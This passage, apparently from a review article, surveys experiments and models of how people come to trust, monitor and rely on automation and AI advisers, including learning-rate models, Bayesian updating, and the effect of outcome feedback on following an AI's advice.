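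For some participants, the automation caught the same share of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the other 11, people with alternating reliability caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate under constant reliability stayed low.

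The experimenters then turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had used automation with constant reliability got better at catching malfunctions, but still did worse than the others. Their earlier experience apparently still affected their monitoring after the shutoff.

Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form an impression of a device when they first encounter it, and the impression hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation that misses two malfunctions in every block soon seems familiar, and people stop checking whether their impression is right. When the number of misses alternates between two and seven, people find it harder to settle on one view, so they keep watching the gauges.

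The results from the constant conditions don't support the explanation that people with alternating reliability stayed alert because they had more misses to catch. The constant condition at 56.25% had the most misses, seven in every block, but its participants did not detect a significantly different share from those at 87.5%. These subgroups had only about six people each, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Other explanations fit less well. The constant and alternating conditions had similar detection rates when participants monitored by hand, and people with alternating reliability didn't neglect the joystick or the fuel to watch the gauges.

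The effect also occurred only when people had other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people whose only task was monitoring the gauges caught misses efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. A settled impression of the automation therefore seems to matter most when people need their attention for something else. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also give attention a central role, and conclude that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

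Participants in the flight simulator couldn't switch the automation off, so the experiment shows carry-over in how closely people watch a system but couldn't test whether they choose to use it. It also measured how well participants detected failures, not their impressions of the automation, so premature cognitive commitment is an inference from their behaviour.

### How a threshold makes reliance persist

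Lee and Moray's equations describe carry-over without explaining why an operator stays in one mode for several trials and then suddenly changes. Gao and Lee offer an explanation based on decision field theory, in which a person's preference builds up as they think about their options, and they decide once it passes a threshold. The original theory, by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, covers single decisions. Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator sees next. On each step of their model:

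1. The operator updates a belief about how capable the automation is. If they can see its performance, the belief moves by a fraction, 1/b₁, of the gap between the belief and the performance. A clear display has a b₁ near 1, which closes almost the whole gap, and a poor display has a much higher one.
2. Trust moves a fraction s of the way from its old value to the belief, plus some random variation. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual control in the same way.
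3. Self-confidence subtracted from trust gives the operator's preference for automatic control.
4. The operator switches to automatic control when the preference rises above a threshold θ, and to manual control when it falls below −θ. In between, they stay in the current mode.

The second step makes attitudes carry over, and the fourth makes behaviour persist. The invented sequence below shows both effects. It uses Gao and Lee's values for s (0.5), the threshold (0.27) and the initial preference (0.3). To keep the arithmetic simple, it leaves out random variation and assumes the operator sees the automation's performance perfectly in both modes. The automation is 0.4 better than the operator when it works and 0.6 worse when it has a fault. Each new preference is therefore half the old preference plus half the performance difference just seen.

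| Trial | Automation | Preference at the start | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | working | 0.30 | automatic |
| 2 | faulty | 0.35 | automatic |
| 3 | faulty | −0.13 | automatic |
| 4 | working | −0.36 | manual |
| 5 | working | 0.02 | manual |
| 6 | working | 0.21 | manual |
| 7 | working | 0.30 | automatic |

On trial 3 the operator already prefers manual control, but not strongly enough to switch, so they use the faulty automation for a second trial. By trial 4 it is working again, but the operator takes over because their trust still reflects the two faults. On trials 5 and 6 they prefer automatic control but stay in manual, because the preference is below the 0.27 needed to switch back. If the fault had lasted only one trial, their trust would still have dropped and recovered, but the preference would have fallen to −0.13 and then risen to 0.14, and the operator would never have left automatic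 control.

This pattern has long runs in one mode and late switches in both directions. Operators with the same preference can also behave differently. An operator with a preference of 0.1 will be in automatic control if that was their last mode, but in manual control if they recently gave up on the automation. A researcher who saw only the current ratings couldn't tell which mode the operator was using.

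The delay after a fault can be much longer if operators can see how well the automation works only while they are using it. The operator in the table would then take over on trial 4 and not see the automation recover. Their preference would keep falling, to −0.48 on trial 5, and then approach −0.6. In Gao and Lee's model, a belief without new information drifts back towards its initial value, but at the setting they chose, it closes only a fiftieth of the gap on each step. Random variation might bring the operator back sooner.

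Trust in Lee and Moray's pump did not recover fully when the pump became reliable again, while in some other experiments people went back to using automation without delay. Gao and Lee suggest that one reason for this difference is that people can judge some automation only while they are using it. They compare a photocopier's automatic sorter, which has to be on before anyone can judge it, with an air traffic controller's radar, which stays visible even when the controller isn't relying on it.

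### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on an experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran a similar juice plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. In some trials the automatic or manual controls had faults, which grew larger as the trials went on. Participants nearly always used automatic control for an entire trial or not at all. Every trial began in automatic control, so people who worked manually for several trials in a row had to turn the automation off each time. Failing to act therefore can't explain why they kept working manually, but distrust or a habit of taking over could.

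The model explained between 74% and 79% of the variance in the four conditions. Gao and Lee chose its settings partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures don't show how well it would predict a new experiment. Their tests of changing one setting at a time in the condition with the 79% fit are more informative. Without a threshold, the simulated operators kept switching between modes, and the model explained only 6% of the variance. With a threshold of 0.7, they never changed their first choice, and the model explained only 4%.

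Carry-over in attitude mattered much less. When trust moved immediately to the current belief (s = 1), the fit was still 77%. When belief moved immediately to the performance just seen (b₁ = 1), the fit was 80%, slightly better than with the chosen setting. Gao and Lee didn't report removing both delays together, so explaining operators' reliance may still require one of them. But their data support the threshold much more strongly than any particular account of how trust lags behind performance. The threshold could represent careful deliberation, the effort of switching or habit, and the fit doesn't show which.

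See's experiment also compared participants who heard continuous sound linked to the state of the plant with participants who heard unrelated noise. Trust and reliance both had less inertia with the meaningful sound. Some of the carry-over in the noise condition therefore probably arose because participants didn't know what the plant was doing, and better information could reduce that part.

### When it makes sense to persist

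Staying in the current mode can be the right decision if switching takes effort or loses output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, mention situations in which the effort of engaging automation outweighs its benefit. Suppose an operator who takes manual control of a pump loses 6 litres of juice while getting used to the flow, then produces 2 litres more per trial than the faulty pump would. Switching is worthwhile only if the fault lasts more than three trials. If most faults end within two trials, an operator who ignores them will produce more juice than one who responds to each.

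Operators also have good reason to wait because a single fault can't reliably show that a controller is broken. Suppose a working controller fails on 5% of trials and a broken one on 50%, and the operator initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the controller is broken. That chance rises to about 17% after one fault and about 67% after two in a row. If one more bad trial would do little harm, the operator can reasonably try the controller again after the first fault and take over after the second.

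With the same numbers, it is reasonable for trust to fall faster than it rises. A fault is ten times as likely from the broken controller as from the sound one, but a trial without a fault is only 1.9 times as likely from the sound one, so four good trials in a row would be needed to outweigh a single fault. The small gains and large drops in Lee and Moray's ratings are therefore not enough to show that their participants were biased against the pump. Showing bias would require comparing the size of the drop with what the fault implied about later performance. The same comparison is needed for the harmless faults in Muir and Moray's experiments, where whether distrust was excessive depends on how often a small irregularity came before a serious failure.

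Persistence is harder to defend when operators could easily get better evidence and don't. An operator who has taken over from a controller could turn it back on for one low-stakes trial to see whether it has recovered. If it has, every further trial in manual control wastes output, and the operator can't see the recovery because they have chosen to stay in manual control. The equivalent mistake with trusted automation is to stop checking it, which can have worse consequences. Lee and See describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

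## How people learn a system's reliability from experience

Fitting Gao and Lee's model did not show how an operator's belief about automation changes from one trial to the next. A more direct method is to ask people to estimate the automation's reliability after every trial.

People can't observe an aid's reliability directly, so they have to estimate it from the aid's successes and failures. A short run of outcomes can be misleading by chance. A long record makes this less likely, but if the aid has changed, most of the record is out of date.

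### Three experiments with ships

The students whose aid fell from 90% to 50% and then recovered were one of eight groups in three ship-classification experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. Strickland and colleagues later analysed all three experiments together. They excluded 20 of the 260 undergraduates because they didn't seem to be engaging with the estimates, for example because they left the slider at its default of 50% more than half the time.

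| Experiment | Condition | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High reliability | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low reliability | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 ships each |
| 2 | Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 ships each |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for 160 ships |
| 3 | Small drop | 90% for 40 ships, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 |
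| 3 | Medium drop | 90% for 40 ships, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% for 40 ships, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 |

Nobody told the participants about the shifts, and only those in the third experiment were given a reliability figure at the start. Each participant gave an estimate after every ship, for a total of 120 or 160. Most earlier researchers had asked for an estimate only after a block of several decisions, which hides the effect of any single outcome.

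On average, people's estimates followed the aid's reliability with a lag and didn't fully reach the true figure in the time available. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that people who had been through a phase of low reliability underestimated the aid once it was performing well again.

The latest outcome also had a large effect on estimates, which were higher just after the aid had been right and lower just after it had been wrong. Psychologists call this extra weight on the newest evidence a *recency effect*. The extra weight makes sense when errors cluster, as they would after a cyberattack on the aid, because an aid that has just been wrong is then more likely to be wrong again.

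In these experiments, however, errors did not cluster within a phase, because the experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each block of ships. An error therefore made another one in the same block slightly less likely. In the 90% phases of the third experiment, the aid made exactly one error in every block of ten ships. After that error, it was certain to be right for the rest of the block, yet this was when people tended to rate it lower. They had no reason to suspect that the number of errors was fixed, so their reaction wasn't foolish, but it didn't help them predict whether the aid would be right about the next ship.

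People tended to accept the advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than they were, so these swings matter most when they lower a person's estimate of the aid below their confidence in their own answer. But Hutchinson and colleagues also found that estimates and acceptance diverged after people had experienced low reliability, so how people learn a system's reliability only partly explains how they rely on it.

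### How the models work

Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each participant's series of estimates. In every model, the participant holds a belief *r* between 0 and 1, and random noise makes the reported estimate differ from it. The models differ in how outcomes change *r*.

The simplest model has no learning. The person's belief about the aid's reliability stays at its starting value, *r*₀, whatever the aid does. This model serves as a baseline because a model of learning should fit better if the person is learning.

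In the *fixed-reliability Bayesian model*, the person assumes that the aid has one true reliability that never changes, and counts:

r = (p + hits) ÷ (p + q + hits + misses)

The numbers p and q represent the person's opinion before they see the aid, as if they had already watched it succeed p times and fail q times. Someone with p = 9 and q = 1 starts with an estimated reliability of 0.90. The model represents the person's full belief as a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible reliability is, and *r* is its average. The order of the outcomes doesn't matter, so four misses last week count as much as four misses in the last minute. The model therefore can't produce a recency effect.

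The *delta rule* has no such memory for totals. After each outcome, the belief moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

new r = old r + α × (outcome − old r)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a belief of 0.80 rises to 0.82 when the aid is right and falls to 0.72 when it is wrong. The delta rule is a running average that gives older outcomes less weight. With this learning rate, the latest outcome has a weight of 10% in the new belief, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%.

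A Bayesian learner follows a delta rule with a learning rate that shrinks as experience builds up. If the learner's belief rests on *n* outcomes, real or imagined, the next outcome moves it by 1/(n + 1) of the gap between the belief and that outcome. People have good reason to learn more and more slowly only if they assume that reliability never changes.

In the *two-speed delta rule*, which Strickland and colleagues call "two-kernel", a person keeps two beliefs at once. Both start at the same value and follow the delta rule, but the slow belief has a low learning rate and the fast belief has a high one. The person normally reports the slow belief. A difference between the two greater than a threshold, T, suggests that something has changed, and the person then reports the fast belief.

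Three models involve *memory sampling*, in which people recall particular outcomes instead of keeping a running average:

- In one, a person recalls a single past outcome or their starting belief. Recent outcomes are more likely to come to mind, in the same proportions as the weights in the delta rule.
- In another, they use either the very last outcome or the average of everything so far.
- In *contingent sampling*, they look for earlier occasions that resemble the present one. If the aid has just been right and then wrong, they recall what happened after previous sequences of right and then wrong.

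The last model is *change-point detection*. The psychologist Charles Gallistel and his colleagues designed it to explain why people in some experiments keep the same estimate for a long time and then change it suddenly. In this model, a person keeps an estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, and then considers whether the system's reliability changed at some earlier moment. If they decide that it did, they ignore the outcomes before that moment and base their new estimate on the outcomes since. They may also later decide that the last change they inferred didn't happen.

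### Two failures in a row

The average settings for participants in the high-reliability condition were a slow learning rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.31. The table below applies them to someone who believes the aid is 90% reliable and then sees two failures and a success. The last column is for a Bayesian learner who assumes the aid's reliability is fixed, started with no opinion about it, and has seen the aid get 36 of 40 ships right.

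| After | Slow belief | Fast belief | Difference | Two-speed estimate | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| First failure | 0.873 | 0.585 | 0.288 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Second failure | 0.847 | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.380 | 0.857 |
| Success | 0.851 | 0.597 | 0.254 | 0.851 | 0.860 |

The first failure lowers the slow belief by 3% and the fast one by 35%. The difference between them is just under the threshold, so the person still reports the slow belief and their estimate hardly changes. The second failure raises the difference well above the threshold, and the estimate drops to 38%. One success then brings the two beliefs close enough for the estimate to return to 85%. Given the same three ships, the Bayesian learner's estimate never falls below 85%.

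These settings are averages, and small changes to them alter the pattern. For example, someone with a threshold of 0.25 would have reported 58.5% after the first failure. Real estimates would also be much more irregular than those in the table, because the noise in this condition had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

The slow belief and the Bayesian estimate are almost the same here, but they diverge with longer experience. Suppose the aid is right on 90% of the first 120 ships and on half of the next 40. The Bayesian learner has seen it be right on 128 of 160 ships, so their estimate is still 80%. A slow belief that started at 90% would be down to about 62%. If the good phase had lasted only 40 ships, the slow belief would still fall to about 62%, but the Bayesian estimate would be 70%. A longer record of success makes the Bayesian estimate fall more slowly when the aid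 gets worse.

The slow belief also accounts for the lag in people's estimates. At a rate of 0.03, it takes 23 ships to close half of any gap, so a phase of 40 ships is too short for the belief to catch up. If an aid's reliability falls to 50% for 40 ships and then returns to 90%, the slow belief is still about 8 points too low after 40 more ships and 2.5 points too low after 80. Slow learning alone can therefore explain a lasting effect of a bad phase, though this arithmetic doesn't rule out a special aversion to failure.

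### Which model fits best

A model with more adjustable settings can almost always fit a set of data more closely, even if the extra settings only capture noise. To allow for this, Strickland and colleagues compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of settings, n is the number of estimates a person gave, and L is the likelihood of those estimates under the model with its best settings. A lower BIC is better. For a person with 160 estimates, each extra setting adds about 5 points to the BIC. The two-speed rule has two more settings than the ordinary delta rule, so it has to improve the fit by more than 10 points to get a lower BIC.

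When Strickland and colleagues summed the BICs of all participants in each condition, the two-speed rule had the best total in seven of the eight conditions. The exception was the start-low condition, where the model that samples one memory at a time had the best total. But one participant with an unusual pattern of responses strongly influenced that result, and without them the two-speed rule fit best there too. The fixed-reliability Bayesian model did poorly, as we would expect given the recency effect. Contingent sampling also did poorly. Because each block had a fixed number of errors, a failure was slightly more likely to be followed by a success than by another failure, so a person who learned from past sequences would have raised their estimate after an error.

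The ordinary delta rule fitted reasonably well, but one learning rate couldn't match both the large effect of the last outcome and the slow drift over many ships. If an aid's accuracy stays at 90%, a belief updated at a rate of 0.35 typically strays about 14 percentage points from the true value, compared with 4 points at a rate of 0.03. The high rate produces strong reactions and unstable beliefs, and the low rate produces the opposite. Switching between two rates can reproduce the mix of both patterns in people's estimates.

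The Bayesian model in the comparison describes someone who is certain that reliability can't change. A Bayesian who thought reliability might change would give recent outcomes more weight, and might respond to surprises much as the two-speed rule predicts. The model's poor performance therefore doesn't prove that people depart from Bayesian reasoning.

### Differences between learners

The result looks different when we count the people each model describes best instead of adding up scores. Strickland and colleagues classified a participant only if the evidence favoured one model over the next best by a factor of at least 3.2 (about 2.3 BIC points), which was possible for 83% of participants. The two-speed rule best described more of them than any other model, but its share ranged from 17% to 48% across conditions, so it never reached a majority. In the large-drop condition, the ordinary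 delta rule described more people (22% against 17%), although the two-speed rule had the better total. A total can favour a model that fits some people much better even if it isn't the best model for most of them.

The model with no updating fitted a substantial minority of participants. They made up 47% of those classified in the small-drop condition, where the aid's reliability never fell below 70%, but only 7% in the start-high condition, where it swung between 95% and 55%. Some may not have been trying to learn. Others may have had little reason to change their estimate when the aid's performance changed so little. The true share of people who don't update could be higher, since Strickland and colleagues had already excluded those who kept leaving the slider at 50%.

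People who did learn also did so in different ways. In the second experiment, participants best described by the two-speed rule reacted strongly to the last outcome and more weakly to long-run changes in reliability. Those best described by change-point detection hardly reacted to the last outcome but did adjust to long-run changes. One unlucky error could make someone in the first group reject the next piece of advice, while someone in the second group would probably treat the advice as before.

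A group average can hide how individuals learn. Suppose an aid's reliability falls from 90% to 50%, and half of its users keep their estimate at 90% while the other half immediately lower theirs to 50%. The average estimate is 70%, which suggests that everyone has adjusted halfway, although no user's estimate is 70%. If users change their estimates suddenly but on different trials, the average will fall gradually, and fitting a delta rule to it will give a low learning rate that describes no individual.

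In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The assistant's accuracy was set at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, saw the correct answer after every trial and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. On average, participants' beliefs moved in the direction a Bayesian learner's would, but only about half as far.

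In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of estimates were identical to the previous one. The slope relating people's actual changes to those predicted by Bayesian updating, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.49 across all the sequences they could classify and 0.95 among the estimates that changed. The 0.95 figure leaves out every occasion when people ignored the evidence or made a change too small to report, so it isn't a learning rate. The 0.49 slope largely reflects a mixture of unchanged estimates and nearly full-sized changes, rather than steady learning at half speed.

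Some people never changed an estimate, even though outcomes differed from their beliefs by as much, on average, as they did for everyone else. By the end of a task, their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for people who had changed theirs at least once. Failing to update isn't always a stable personal trait, since many participants whose responses best fitted no updating in one task did update in another.

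### Does a good fit reveal the mental process?

The two-speed rule reproduces the estimates in the ship experiments reasonably well, including the gap between estimates made after a success and those made after a failure. This makes it a useful summary, and perhaps a way to predict when someone will overestimate an aid's reliability. The rule's good fit is weaker evidence that people keep two beliefs in mind and compare them.

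The model that fits best in a comparison can still miss patterns in the data. The single-memory model, for example, missed some patterns in the estimates of even those participants whose data favoured it. Different processes can also lead to nearly identical predictions. A person who averages many remembered outcomes, with recent ones more likely to come to mind, will give almost the same estimates as someone who follows the delta rule and recalls no past outcomes. The two differ only if people recall very few outcomes, because their estimates would then vary with which ones came to mind.

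Researchers can check how serious this problem is by simulating people who follow a known model and seeing whether the analysis identifies it. Biswas and colleagues did this for sequences of ten trials. The analysis identified the right model 60% of the time when the simulated person never updated, 40% of the time when they reacted differently to good and bad news, and only 4% to 16% of the time for several other kinds of learner. These percentages are rough because each simulation used only 25 sequences, but ten trials are clearly too few to show much about how an individual thinks. The ship experiments collected at least 12 times as many estimates per person, which should make the models easier to tell apart, especially when reliability changes a lot.

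People may change their responses abruptly even when their beliefs change gradually. Gallistel and his colleagues had people estimate the proportion of coloured rings in a box from one draw at a time. Participants often kept the same estimate for many draws and then changed it abruptly, and the researchers argued that no model that updated on every trial could explain this. In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2020) compared models that updated on every trial with models that did not, using eight datasets from three laboratories. The models that updated on every trial consistently fitted better. A later paper with the same main title (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024) reports experiments in which the stepwise pattern of estimates depended on whether people knew that the contents of the box could change, and on how much effort it took to move the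 slider.

The two-speed rule would have better support if it correctly predicted people's estimates in new situations. If people switch to a fast belief when two beliefs diverge, two failures close together should lower estimates far more than two failures 20 ships apart. With the average settings in the worked example, the estimate would fall to 38% in the first case and stay above 80% in the second. An experimenter could test this using two sequences with the same overall reliability. The ordinary delta rule also predicts a lower estimate right after closely spaced failures, but not a sudden change after the second failure.

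### Beyond students and a single aid

The ship experiments involved students at one university, one task and at most 160 decisions. The adults in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues were 42 years old on average and used an AI assistant for more familiar tasks. They too tended to adjust their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but by too little. They decided whether to let the AI answer mainly based on how accurate they believed it was.

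Students in the ship experiments reacted to recent outcomes more strongly than a Bayesian learner would, while users of the AI assistant reacted about half as strongly as one. Differences in the length of the experiments could explain much of this. When Biswas and colleagues couldn't estimate how firm a person's starting opinion was, they usually treated it as worth ten outcomes. A Bayesian learner with that starting point moves its estimate 9% of the way toward the latest outcome after the first trial, 5% after the tenth and 0.6% after the 150th. Compared with this learner, someone with a constant learning rate of 3% would look too cautious throughout a ten-trial task and far too reactive by the end of a long one.

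In the AI experiment, people also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy was different there. This can be reasonable when someone knows little about the new task, but it could mislead someone who moved from pictures to grammar, where the assistant's accuracy dropped from 90% to 30%. Models that track a single aid on a single task don't account for this kind of transfer.

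Many AI systems also state how confident they are in each answer, so users have to learn how far to trust those statements. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied this with 200 online participants. In each of 50 trials, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour of moving dots was more numerous, along with a confidence figure, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to the feedback. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its confidence was a fair guide in one, too high in another, too low in a third, and reversed in the last, where high confidence was a sign of error.

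Li and Steyvers's model extends the delta rule from a single belief to a line:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 50% chance of being right has log-odds of 0. The intercept, b, represents general trust in the AI, and the slope, w, represents how informative the person thinks the AI's confidence is. After each trial, both change in proportion to the error in the person's prediction.

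On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, which means they gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when it stated 50% confidence and an 89% chance when it stated 90%. If an overconfident AI then makes a mistake after stating 90%, those chances fall to 55% and 82%, based on the average learning rates for errors in that condition (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w). A single confident mistake therefore lowers belief in all the AI's answers, including those given with low confidence, but hardly changes how the person interprets its stated confidence.

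People learned quickly when the AI was overconfident or underconfident. In the overconfident condition, their judgements were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten, about the same as with well-calibrated confidence. Reversed confidence was harder to learn, and accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%. In that condition, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. The successful learners ended up with a negative slope, which means they had understood the reversal. The rest had a slope close to zero, which means they had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right but hadn't learned that it was a sign the AI was wrong.

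This supports the idea that people outside a student sample also learn from prediction errors, and that some learn far less than others. The setting was still favourable for learning, because participants only had to judge the AI and couldn't form their own opinion about the dots. They also found out immediately whether the AI was right, while many users find out much later or never.

Errors in the ship experiments were also unrelated to any visible feature of the ships, so participants could learn only the system's overall reliability. In practice, a doctor may know that an algorithm does badly for patients with certain symptoms. After an error with such a patient, it would make sense for the doctor to lower their estimate of the algorithm's reliability only for similar patients, but a model with a single belief about reliability would lower it for all patients.

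Strickland and colleagues also point out that operators with several tasks may stop tracking an aid when they are busy and fall back on their previous estimate. They couldn't measure how often this happens, because their participants had only one task and had to give an estimate after every ship. Experienced operators, who may have used a system thousands of times, also have less to gain from revising their estimate after each outcome, and may change it only when something looks seriously wrong. Their estimates would then look more like the change-point model's than like those of a student with 160 ships to classify.

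## What people learn when nobody tells them who was right

Most of the models that Strickland and colleagues fitted to the ship data require feedback after each ship on whether the aid was right. The delta rule, for example, moves a belief up after a correct answer and down after a wrong one. Outside the laboratory, people often don't get this feedback. A manager who asks an AI model to help choose between two job candidates will see how the chosen candidate performs, but not how the other would have done.

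### Outcome feedback and its substitutes

Outcome feedback may show the correct answer on the screen. If there are only two options, a tone that sounds when the person's final answer is wrong gives the same information. A summary such as "the system was right on 16 of the last 20 cases" is less detailed, because it doesn't identify the four errors.

Without outcome feedback, people have to judge a system by weaker cues:

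- *Agreement*: the system gives the answer that the person had already reached.
- *Stated confidence*: the system attaches "I'm sure" or "90%" to its answer.
- *Fluency*: the answer is clear, detailed and well argued.
- *Later consequences*: an investment loses money or a patient recovers, though the advice may not be the reason.

A cue helps people judge a system's reliability only if it differs between reliable and unreliable systems. Suppose an AI model writes equally polished answers whether it is right or wrong. Users then learn no more about its reliability from the polish of a hundred answers than from the polish of one, because a model that is right half the time would write polished answers just as often as a model that is right 90% of the time.

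AI advice can change people's confidence even when they get no feedback. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip. In one study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or none. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, although nobody had told them whether their plans were any good. In another study, the researchers removed a key step from the AI's advice, and people who took the advice often didn't notice it was missing.

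### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Cameron Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is, with and without outcome feedback. Their four experiments all followed much the same procedure:

1. Participants answered 30 two-option questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth of the same size would have the smoother surface.
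2. They discussed four of these questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation. A *helpful* adviser argued for the correct answer all four times, a *mixed* adviser twice and an *unhelpful* adviser never.
3. In the feedback groups, the screen showed the correct answer after each conversation.
4. They discussed a fifth question, on which the adviser always argued against their first answer.

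The last three columns below show the share of people whose final answer to the fifth question matched the adviser's. Since everyone initially disagreed with the adviser, this share is a switch fraction calculated across people.

| Experiment | People | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | AI | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | AI | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
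| 3 | 106 | AI | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | AI | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | 103 | one-line hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | 114 | one-line hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | 140 | AI | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | 123 | another participant | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed the helpful AI adviser much more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues ran the first two experiments at different times, so differences between the two groups of students could explain some of the contrast. In the third experiment, they assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

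The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is too small to show that people preferred the unhelpful adviser. With 97 people split between the two groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so a moderate preference for either adviser is possible. The evidence that feedback increased the advantage of a helpful record is much stronger.

Participants followed the adviser less often overall in the third experiment because the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so following the adviser meant giving up a right answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one they felt unsure about, with average confidence of just over 20%.

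Even with feedback, people made poor use of the unhelpful adviser's record. When an adviser is always wrong on two-option questions, a user can get every answer right by choosing the opposite. Yet 61% of people in the first experiment followed the adviser after seeing it fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would have chosen the adviser's answer by chance about 40% of the time. In a colour-judgement experiment, people's trust ratings also did not follow the system's reliability, even with feedback.

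### Reliance started high

People relied heavily on the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved reliable. In the first experiment, participants followed the mixed adviser in 77% of their disagreements with it in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. For the unhelpful adviser, the figure fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, without feedback, reliance did not change systematically across the conversations.

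Good performance had a smaller effect. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI followed it 83% of the time in the first conversation and 90% of the time after it had given four correct answers, a difference that could be due to chance. But reliance that starts at 83% can't rise much, and the comparison was slightly biased against the helpful adviser. It argued for the truth in the first conversation but for a falsehood half the time on the fifth question, and false claims were harder to defend. In a later analysis that balanced true and false claims, reliance rose from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore have helped, but it is clearer that errors reduced reliance when people found out about them.

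Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found a similar asymmetry with human advisers. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, they report that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

People without feedback did notice some bad advice. When the AI disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right, but only 48% of the time if it was wrong. They didn't carry this scepticism over to the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

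### Fluent arguments and human advisers

Each hint in the third experiment was one sentence that gave an answer without reasons. Overall, 17% of people adopted the hint's answer to the fifth question, and 42% adopted the answer the AI argued for in conversation. The advice on that question was always wrong, so the conversations more than doubled the number of people who gave up a correct answer, compared with the hints.

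With feedback, a good record also raised reliance on hints, from 6% to 25%, so people can learn that a source is reliable without conversation or rapport. Conversation seems to have added persuasive power beyond that, though there was some sign in participants' confidence ratings that a good record mattered more in conversation.

In the fourth experiment, some participants acted as advisers to others. Across all five conversations, decision-makers ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. They also gave the AI much more credit for a good record. After four correct answers, a human adviser was hardly more persuasive than one who had been right half the time.

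This difference probably reflects the quality of the arguments more than a general preference for machines. The researchers told the human advisers which answer to defend but not why it was correct. When defending a correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Decision-makers knew only that they had "an advisor", and those with a human adviser guessed at about chance level whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

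### When agreement is informative

In some earlier experiments, people learned about advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe a study in which Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people when historical events had happened and gave them an adviser's best guess with a range around it. Even someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can tell that 1450 is a poor guess, and that an adviser who gives a range from 1100 to 2020 has little idea of the date. People can tell much less about an adviser who must choose between two options.

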